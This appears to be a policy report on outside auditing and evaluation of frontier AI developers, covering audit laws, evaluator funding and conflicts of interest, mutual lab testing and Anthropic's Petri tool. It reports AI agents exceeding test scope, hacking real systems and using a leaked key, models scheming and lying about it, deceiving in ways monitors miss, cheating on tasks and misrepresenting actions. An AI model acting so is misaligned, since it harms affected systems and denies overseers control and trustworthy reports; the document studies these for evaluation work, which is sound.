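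Illinois's audit requirement may change before anyone performs an audit. Miller (2026) reported in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* that technology lobbyists planned to seek amendments. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thinks the requirement makes the Illinois law more exposed to a federal challenge than similar laws in California and New York. Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead, but only if its rules on reducing catastrophic risk and on independent audits are at least as strict.

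### California, New York and OpenAI's request

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose most of the other duties in the Illinois law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and tell the state about risks from models they use internally. But neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Both laws only require developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that used none could presumably comply by saying so.

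| | California and New York | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Developer describes any it uses | Annual audit |
| Who chooses the outsider? | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | No rule requiring a paid auditor | Developer, whatever the result |
| What the public sees about it | Developer's description | Summary and redacted audit report |

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about a clause in OpenAI's framework in their dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Under California's law, outsiders had to argue from the published text. An auditor with access to internal records could have reported how OpenAI had understood the clause before the release.

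In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. These requests were sensible, given that its own models had attacked Hugging Face before their release. But they covered only what developers do themselves, and none would have given an outside auditor the right to check that work.

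OpenAI's motives may have been mixed. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar argument about cost against state regulation a year earlier. Kimura accepted that the rules might also be necessary. The rules could later help auditors by creating a record of incidents during development, but only if another law, such as the one in Illinois, let auditors see it.

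### Europe's external evaluators

In the EU, either the developer or the Commission can choose an outside tester. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer whose model could pose a systemic risk brings in external evaluators. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they don't need the developer's invitation.

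The code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other appropriate ways that they comply with the Act. A developer can therefore avoid the code's specific rules on evaluators, but not the Act or the Commission's power to investigate.

In June 2026 the AI Office was still deciding what qualifications and independence to expect of evaluators hired by developers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the question, tentatively on July 15, 18 days before its enforcement powers were due to begin. Until the Office decides, developers can't be sure it will accept their evaluators, and evaluators don't know which commercial ties would disqualify them. The workshop did not cover experts the Commission itself appoints.

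These rules could determine who gets much of the future work. A strict independence test might exclude companies that sell other services to developers, and a demanding test of technical experience might exclude general auditing firms. If the Office insisted on both, few organizations would qualify, and developers might wait months for one of them.

### Will governments do the testing themselves?

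Governments already do some testing themselves. The British and American institutes test models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. In July 2025, the AI Office was one of three government bodies that tested AI agents' hacking ability for an international exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The office was therefore building its own expertise in the same year it sought contractors.

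Britain is also paying for new testing methods outside the institute. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) describes a center that will help create evaluation tools, mainly for highly capable systems. The center could supply outside evaluators with better methods or compete with them for staff and contracts, and may well do both.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing the government to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release. Founders Pledge reports that developers would give agencies up to 30 days of early access. Outside evaluators often get only a few days. Wilson Sonsini says the order fits the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation, so a developer might still be able to refuse.

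Congress is considering a stronger measure, the SAFE AI Act. Transformer reports that this discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. If it became law, government staff would do much of what METR and Apollo now do as embedded evaluators, and companies could not simply withdraw their access. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.

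Staffing is the main obstacle. Founders Pledge describes the British, American and European testing bodies as small teams that have to use outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". It raises money for outside organizations, so it has a reason to emphasize this need, but the contracts support its view. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act, has also warned that public authorities lose technical experts to better-paying technology companies. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter quotes him as calling the lack of money and talent "one of the main challenges" in enforcing the law.

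Government teams can also lose political support. Founders Pledge thinks this has already begun in Britain, and it gave $100,000 to a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, partly to defend the institute. If a new government closed its institute, an outside organization with several funders could keep testing, but it would lose that government's contracts and possibly the access that developers had granted at officials' request.

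Governments will probably do more testing themselves where the work needs secret information or legal powers. Intelligence agencies know more than METR does about how foreign hackers operate, and only a state can order a company to open its records. Outside organizations are more likely to keep work that needs rare skills for a short time or that assesses the government's own methods. A larger government institute may buy fewer routine tests but still need an organization like SaferAI to check its reasoning.

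### Results that only the state sees

The EU has good reason to keep its new tests private, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass. But outsiders then can't check whether a test measures what the Commission thinks it does, or run it on a model the Commission has not chosen.

FAR.AI's earlier findings about manipulation by Gemini were public. If FAR.AI found the same fault with a test built for the AI Office, the Commission could press Google to fix it and might be more likely to succeed. But a customer choosing between Gemini and Claude might never learn about the fault, and a rival developer might not know to look for it in its own model.

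The Office could publish scores without revealing the questions. It will also be in a better position than almost anyone to compare developers, because it can request access and test every model with the same procedure. But governments have reasons to withhold scores. A low score on a hacking safeguard could show criminals which model to use, and a government that relies on a company's models may not want to embarrass that company.

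Illinois law will keep some of the most useful comparisons between developers from the public. It exempts individual incident reports and developers' assessments of internal risks from public-records requests. From 2029, the state will publish an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymous and combined. If the report counted six incidents among four developers, readers could not tell whether one company had caused all six. The redacted audits will name the company, but their results may not be comparable because auditors may use different methods.

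A common format for recording test results and test conditions would help with that last problem. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members, has designed one. Founders Pledge gave the group $63,000 for a public dashboard and reports that the American center has adopted the format. Readers could therefore compare the center's results with those from METR or a developer, if the center released them.

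## Who pays for outside scrutiny, and does the money bias it?

Outside safety organizations are funded by donors, governments, investors and sometimes the developers they assess. METR and the auditing institute AVERI take no cash from developers. Apollo Research charges developers for its evaluations and has started selling software. The best evidence on whether such payments bias the results comes from factories in India, where auditors reported much more honestly once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. However, independent funding was only one part of that reform, and METR has none of the other parts.

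| Organization | Legal form | Funding reported | What developers provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | About $71 million in commitments over six months, August 2026 | Free model access |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | $7.5 million of a $13 million target, January 2026 | Offers of free model use |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | First round of venture investment, January 2026 | Fees for evaluations |

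### Donations and free model access

METR's listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI.

The $71 million is nearly five times the roughly $15 million that METR was seeking in November 2025 for its three main lines of work. However, the $71 million is promised money and may cover several years.

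AVERI is much smaller. According to Kahn, its $13 million target would pay for 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, METR's commitments would pay for a staff of 50 for about three years. METR may spend more per person, since its *Careers* page promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs.

Neither organization takes developers' money, but both accept free use of models. Brundage reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which is only 0.6% of its new commitments. METR depends on developers much more for permission than for money. It could probably pay for that kind of use if a developer stopped providing it, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model or a model's hidden reasoning,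 because developers don't sell it.

### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and legal duties for another project. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh its public mission alongside shareholders' financial interests.

Apollo Research said it made the change partly because demand for its work was growing. It also said safety tools were far behind what the most capable systems required, so the work had to become much larger. Apollo expected AI safety to be a large market and wanted to help shape it. The venture firm 50Y led the investment, and investors offered more money than Apollo accepted. Donors still pay for some of the research and governance work.

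Apollo may sell products to companies it assesses, which could bias its findings. It said it would give priority to customers "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are at the frontier of development. One of the claims Apollo is examining in its pilot at OpenAI depends on how well the company monitors its models, and Apollo's product Watcher is a monitoring tool. If OpenAI bought Watcher, Apollo would be judging its own product and might be too lenient. If OpenAI did not, Apollo might be too harsh, because a finding that OpenAI's monitoring was weak would also be an argument for buying Watcher.

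American law restricts similar arrangements in accounting. After the scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limited what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit. No such law covers AI evaluators, so Apollo has to rely on its own safeguards.

Some of Apollo's safeguards are in its corporate structure. A separate team builds the products. One of the three board seats is reserved for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, a second seat will go to a mission director, but the two would still hold only a third of the votes, and the announcement mentions no veto. Apollo also bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at an independently assessed price, which protects the charity's assets but has little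 bearing on whether an evaluation is fair.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes other safeguards. Apollo generally charges a market price for evaluations, because it thinks the field should pay evaluators fairly, as established industries do. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result. It takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

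Apollo published these rules two months before the conversion, and they do not mention product sales. A software subscription is neither a grant nor an investment, so a developer could apparently pay Apollo for an evaluation and for Watcher in the same year. Apollo could reduce the problem by naming the developers that buy its software or refusing to sell it to any company it is assessing.

Product sales could also make Apollo more independent, though much depends on who buys Watcher. An evaluator that gets 40% of its income from one developer might have to dismiss staff if it lost that customer. It could more easily risk offending the developer if a thousand ordinary businesses bought its software and the developer provided only 2% of its income.

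### What OpenAI pays for and what it controls

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to compensate all its outside assessors with cash, free model use or both, and that some decline. It also says that payment never depends on the results.

That promise covers only the current job. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor earns $200,000 a year from a developer and has a 90% chance of getting the same work next year after a favorable report, but a 60% chance after a harsh one. Even if no contract mentions the result and this year's fee is the same either way, writing the harsh report lowers the assessor's expected income next year by 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000.

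The contract excerpts OpenAI published also give it considerable control over what assessors can say. Assessors may use their work for research and academic publication, but not commercially, and only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI says the review is for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract treats results from unreleased models as confidential, and it counts each version of a model separately.

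An assessor might, for example, find that an early version of an OpenAI model deceives its users. OpenAI might then retrain the model and release a better version. The assessor could test the public version and write about it, but would still need permission to describe what the early version did. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding would have little practical value.

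These terms apply whether or not the assessor accepts payment, so declining it does not give an organization the right to publish. Apollo's later pilot at OpenAI has better publication terms, because OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Economists have run an experiment on how payment affects environmental auditors, though nobody has run one on AI evaluators. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

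The system already had rules against cheating. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The sample was 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

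1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Repeat measurements at plants in the old system showed that 59% exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while auditors had reported 7%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

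Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors joining the new system.

The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up their wastewater. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report.

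Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each of the four parts contributed, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the people checking them. In response to the results, Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues.

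### What carries over to AI

The experiment is a strong warning against letting developers choose and pay their auditors with nobody checking the work, even if the auditors are competent and could lose their licenses. Under Illinois's audit law, developers will choose and pay their auditors. The fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor could still attract clients by earning a reputation for leniency, a problem Duflo and colleagues described in Gujarat.

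The remedy is less certain to work for AI. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms in the experiment, so a plant could not predict which one it would get. Only a handful of organizations can examine a frontier developer, and some would have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. If two remained, a random draw would always pick one of the same two. Learning a developer's systems also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

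One advantage of having few auditors is that each has a reputation worth protecting. If METR approved a model that then caused a disaster, everyone would know whose judgment had failed. But Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reports reliable without oversight. Before the 2008 crisis, the few large agencies that dominated the credit rating market rated some financial products too favorably.

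The repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI. Two competent teams with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney. But METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed by a factor of about 24 depending on how METR counted cheating, and researchers have no agreed test for hidden goals. If an evaluator's pay depended on matching a second evaluator's results, both might choose the most conventional method, even if it was a poor one.

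For simple tests, though, repeat checks could work better in AI than in Gujarat, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's pollution changes from day to day. A second team could run the same tests on that copy months later, if the developer had kept it and gave the team access. This would expose invented or careless results, but not a badly designed test.

The central fund is the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a fee into a common pool, and a government or an independent board could hire the evaluators. METR's donors already do something similar by paying for its work at several companies. But METR still needs an invitation from each developer, nobody routinely repeats its measurements, and its income doesn't depend on their accuracy. Duflo and colleagues doubted that higher pay alone would have changed much in Gujarat, because without checks, auditors could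 have kept the extra money without reporting more accurately. Donations give METR the means to be honest, but the experiment doesn't show that such funding alone is enough.

Brundage proposes checking AI auditors through a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that inspects American financial auditors. The new body could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, and pay salaries high enough to attract technical staff. This would copy the supervision in Gujarat without requiring a large pool of auditors.

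Honest reports will change a developer's conduct only if an unfavorable one has consequences. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. The fines in Illinois are small for a company with billions in revenue, so most of the pressure would have to come from customers and investors.

The few published AI assessments show no clear link between payment and leniency. Apollo was working under contract when it advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. METR has published harsh criticism without payment, but it has also softened some of its reports. These examples are weak evidence about the effect of money, because the public sees only published findings.

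### Access, jobs and friendships

METR softened its reports because it needs good relationships with developers. In its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR was reluctant to contest the companies' redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It also tried not to draw attention to differences in ability or safety between the companies.

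Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, but it distorts a report if the author is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. Suppose METR had ten minor points in a company's favor and ten against it, all equally well supported, and kept eight of the favorable points but only four of the unfavorable ones. Readers would see twice as many good points as bad ones, though every sentence was true. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that its editing was this uneven.

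The missing comparisons are a greater loss. METR had examined four companies over the same month, which no developer could have done. A reader choosing between the companies, or a regulator deciding which to inspect first, would have wanted to know how they differed. METR left out the comparisons even though it did not depend on developers' money.

Job prospects also tie evaluators to developers. Kahn reports that few people have the technical and governance skills to audit AI developers, and that those developers often lure them away with lucrative offers. An evaluator who hopes for such an offer has a reason not to offend, though finding a serious fault might also impress a future employer. Movement from developers to outside organizations has clear benefits, because former employees know what questions to ask. Barnes and Brundage both worked at OpenAI before they founded organizations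 to scrutinize developers.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, as it did when a member of its Anthropic team received a job offer from the company. Apollo goes further on financial interests by removing anyone who has them from the work, but its published rule does not mention friendships or hopes of a job. Strict rules could be hard to follow in such a small field, because excluding everyone with a close friend at a developer might leave METR with too few staff.

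Outsiders can't fully check these ties either. METR's confidentiality levels cover its funding and its relationships with labs as well as technical secrets, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Some of this information, such as the existence of an unannounced project, may need protection, but readers have to trust METR to disclose whatever affects its judgment.

### Donors with a stake in the result

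A donor who works at a developer may own shares that would lose value after a damaging audit. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. AVERI accepts money from current and former employees as long as they are not executives, and says no single donor provides most of its funding.

Brundage told Kahn that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, since someone who wanted to protect a developer would have little reason to fund a campaign for audits. AVERI also doesn't plan to become a regular auditor, so a donor could not buy a favorable report from it. But AVERI is helping to write the standards that auditors will use, and a small change in a standard could benefit every developer.

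METR's rule is stricter but leaves gaps. It applies to employees, so a former employee or an outside investor with a large shareholding could apparently still donate. The rule may also cost METR large donations. Kahn reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public within a year or two. That would let many employees sell their shares, and some of those most worried about AI might want to give the proceeds to METR.

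Donors can also have influence because there are so few of them. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, gave the research group Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. It also funds AVERI. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, has given to both AVERI and METR. If one of these funders lost interest in outside scrutiny, several organizations could lose funding at the same time.

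Grantmakers also have conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, barred staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list and from trading on non-public information. Index funds were exempt, so staff could still have a small indirect stake in a developer.

Donors may also push results in the opposite direction from developers. Many donors worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and an organization that kept finding little danger might have trouble raising money from them. METR's experience in 2026 gives some reassurance. While it was raising $71 million, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was low, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not much more capable than models already in use.

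## Are developers taking over this work too?

Outside organizations will keep attracting money only if developers leave them useful work. Developers have already tried comparing models across companies, which a single company seemed unlikely to do on its own. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic later released a free tool that can test any company's models. But the two companies have not published a second round of mutual tests, and Anthropic gave its tool to a nonprofit so that people would trust the results.

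### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests and published their findings at the same time in late August.

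| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Obeying the business that set the model up when a user tries to override it | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's training) | o3 and o4-mini beat the Claude models |
| Avoiding invented facts when the model can't look things up | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made more errors |
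| Avoiding scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, with almost no difference between the companies overall |

The scheming tests used 13 scenarios, and OpenAI ran each one 100 times. In one scenario, an agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then discovers that the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI checked whether agents misbehaved and whether they lied about it afterward. OpenAI had designed the tests with Apollo Research, so even this comparison between developers relied partly on outside expertise.

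OpenAI also noticed a difference that the scores did not capture. When o3 planned to lie, it usually stated the plan plainly in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4 often avoided such language even while deceiving someone, which would make its deception harder to monitor.

Anthropic tested for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful tasks, such as making drugs. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that Anthropic's models were more cautious but regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

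These results are a weak basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI did not attempt an exact comparison because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's. It had developed almost all the scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller models, which may have made the tests harder for OpenAI's models than for Claude. Each company also used its own methods, so the two reports aren't directly comparable, as heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out.

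In the test for invented facts, the models' ranking depends on the scoring. The Claude models gave fewer false answers than o3, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers about real people.

The exercise came too late to affect any release, since both companies tested models that were already public and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before publishing the findings. OpenAI had also reached similar conclusions about its reasoning models internally. However, Anthropic's tests included subjects that OpenAI had not made a priority, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behavior. Apollo's founders argued in 2023 that a second team is useful because it makes different mistakes, and a rival developer can evidently provide that benefit too.

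A rival also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But when two companies test each other, each knows that a harsh report may bring one in return. That could make both more careful or more lenient, and one exercise is too little evidence to tell which.

### The deal that fell through

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

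OpenAI and Anthropic later came close to another agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The talks apparently took place before the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of summer 2026. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks got as far as drawing up contracts, then ended for unknown reasons.

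Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests several obstacles. A rival that tests a model learns where its safeguards fail. The rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is known as distillation. And if the company released the model despite a rival's written warning, that warning could be damaging evidence in court. This risk would make a warning hard to ignore, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason not to invite one. These explanations are plausible, though neither company has publicly confirmed them.

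A nonprofit evaluator can also create a record that damages a developer, but it has much less use for what it learns because it doesn't sell a competing model. It also needs fewer agreements. If the nine companies in the AI Safety Index all tested one another, they would need 36 agreements, one for each pair (9 × 8 / 2), while a single outside evaluator would need nine to test them all.

In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed that leading developers review one another's models before release, with government intervention as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Lehane thought they could do so without an exemption from competition law, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI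 Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but he did not announce any new mutual tests.

Smaller companies may not trust agreements among the leading developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The same objection would apply to a few large developers certifying each other's models.

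### How Petri works

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI models to test other AI models. A researcher starts by writing a short instruction, called a seed, which might ask whether a model would resort to blackmail to protect its goals. Petri then uses three models:

1. The auditor plans a scenario and acts it out. It can write the tested model's initial instructions, send messages as a user, invent tools and make up their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
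2. The target is the model under test.
3. The judge reads the conversation and scores it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy.

People then read the most worrying conversations. Anthropic says a researcher can test a new idea about a model's behavior with only minutes of hands-on work. Without such a tool, researchers often have to build each fictional company, with its emails and documents, and read the transcripts themselves.

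In the tool's first demonstration, Anthropic used 111 seeds on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behavior, about 0.15, which was slightly lower than GPT-5's. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 all scored above 0.4. Anthropic's tool had ranked Anthropic's newest model first. That doesn't mean the test was unfair, but a skeptical reader would want someone else to repeat it. Anthropic also warned that precise comparisons were difficult because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested.

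The demonstration also exposed a weakness of invented scenarios. Some models tried to report apparent wrongdoing at a fictional company, sometimes even when the conduct was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspected that the models were partly following a familiar story. If so, a test like this may show more about how a model continues a story than about how it would behave at a real company.

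Anthropic had used automated auditors similar to Petri for the Claude 4 system card and the exercise with OpenAI, and it has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The British government's AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to build tests for Sonnet 4.5, and later made the tool a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. The institute was borrowing a developer's tool, whereas in 2024 a developer, OpenAI, had borrowed tasks from METR, an outside organization.

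### Judges from rival companies

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, made the comparison less dependent on Anthropic's own models. Anthropic expanded the list to 181 seeds and ran each one twice per target, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored each target's 362 conversations.

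Suppose each judge scores its own company's models 0.06 (an invented number) too low for misbehavior. When Anthropic averages the three judges' scores, its own models, Google's and OpenAI's each score 0.02 too low, so the comparison among them stays fair. A model from xAI gets no such benefit, because xAI has no judge on the panel.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with about equal results. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it. Anthropic also reported that recent Claude models mentioned being in a test much more often than Gemini 3 Pro did, which weakens confidence in its own models' scores.

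Anthropic tried to make the tests harder to recognize by rewriting seeds and adding a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in Claude models' mentions of being tested. But they also made some temptations so subtle that models missed them. A model that misses a chance to misbehave will look well behaved, so a more realistic test can produce a better score even if the model would have misbehaved had it noticed the chance.

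### Why Anthropic gave Petri away

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose other testing tools include Inspect and Scout. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the transfer coincided with a third version of Petri. Anthropic wanted Petri to stay independent of any developer so that people across the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible". *Automated alignment evaluations have a place* quotes the tool's documentation, which describes Petri as a collaboration between Meridian and the British institute.

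Outsiders may have lost some of their technical advantage. Anthropic built a good comparison tool and improved it for months, and a government institute adopted it. Meridian took over a tool that already worked. If this becomes the pattern, nonprofits will maintain the important tools that developers build.

It could also mean that developers still need outsiders. Anthropic had good practical reasons to keep control of a tool it used on every new model, but it decided that the results would be more convincing if the tool belonged to someone else.

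Both interpretations are partly right, because building a test and vouching for its results are different jobs. Meridian's control of the code makes it harder for a developer to bias the tool in its own favor, but Anthropic can still run Petri on its own models, choose the seeds and decide which scores to publish. The handover therefore did less for credibility than it might seem. To prevent selective reporting, an outsider would have to run the same version on every company's models and publish all the results. Anyone can do this with public models, since Petri is free.

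Outsiders are still starting their own comparisons. On December 1, 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests leading models on 17 safety benchmarks. In its test of whether agents cheat on tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so the gap may partly reflect the type of model. Even so, Google would have had little reason to publish that result itself, and few people would have trusted it if it had come from OpenAI.

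### Developers' advice on how to test them

Developers can influence outside work without taking it over. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, published a report on outside assessments. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026 and hopes it will inform national and international standards.

OpenAI wants evaluators to state what kind of claim a test supports. A test might show the most a model can do, how well its safeguards withstand an attack, or how it compares with other models. Each purpose needs a different setup. OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how much computing power they allowed the model and how they checked for problems such as cheating, refusals and deliberate underperformance.

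Its examples show why these details matter. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that involved cheating. In one of the British institute's hacking tests, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit. A reader who didn't know about the limit could mistake the score for the model's full ability, when it is only a minimum.

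Most of this is good advice, and some of it could make OpenAI's own models look more dangerous. But OpenAI also proposes its own software, Codex CLI, as an example of a shared setup for comparing coding agents from different companies, which could favor its models. The suggestion may be innocent, since Codex CLI is free and open source, but a neutral body should check whether rival models do worse in it before making it a standard.

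OpenAI left out how outsiders should test for misalignment because it thought the question needed more work. METR and Apollo most need agreed methods for this kind of testing, and they can still write the standards themselves.

Some developers give advice and also control the final report. Google DeepMind let its outside testers choose their own methods and paid them for their time, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But Google's staff then took the testers' data, rated how serious the harms were and wrote the reports. Under this arrangement, outsiders who find a fault don't decide how it is reported to the public.

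### Security as a reason to restrict access

In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the limits of two outside hacking tests. In the first, the British institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. It told them which systems were off limits but did not explain how they could use the internet. It later counted 19 events in which models exceeded the scope of the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another company's agent had left in public. The institute stopped the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

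The second incident happened at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

OpenAI responded by planning a review of how it handles outside testing. The review would cover how to identify risky tests, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, how to isolate and monitor the models, and when to stop. The same month, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, which gave developers another reason to worry about outside testers' security.

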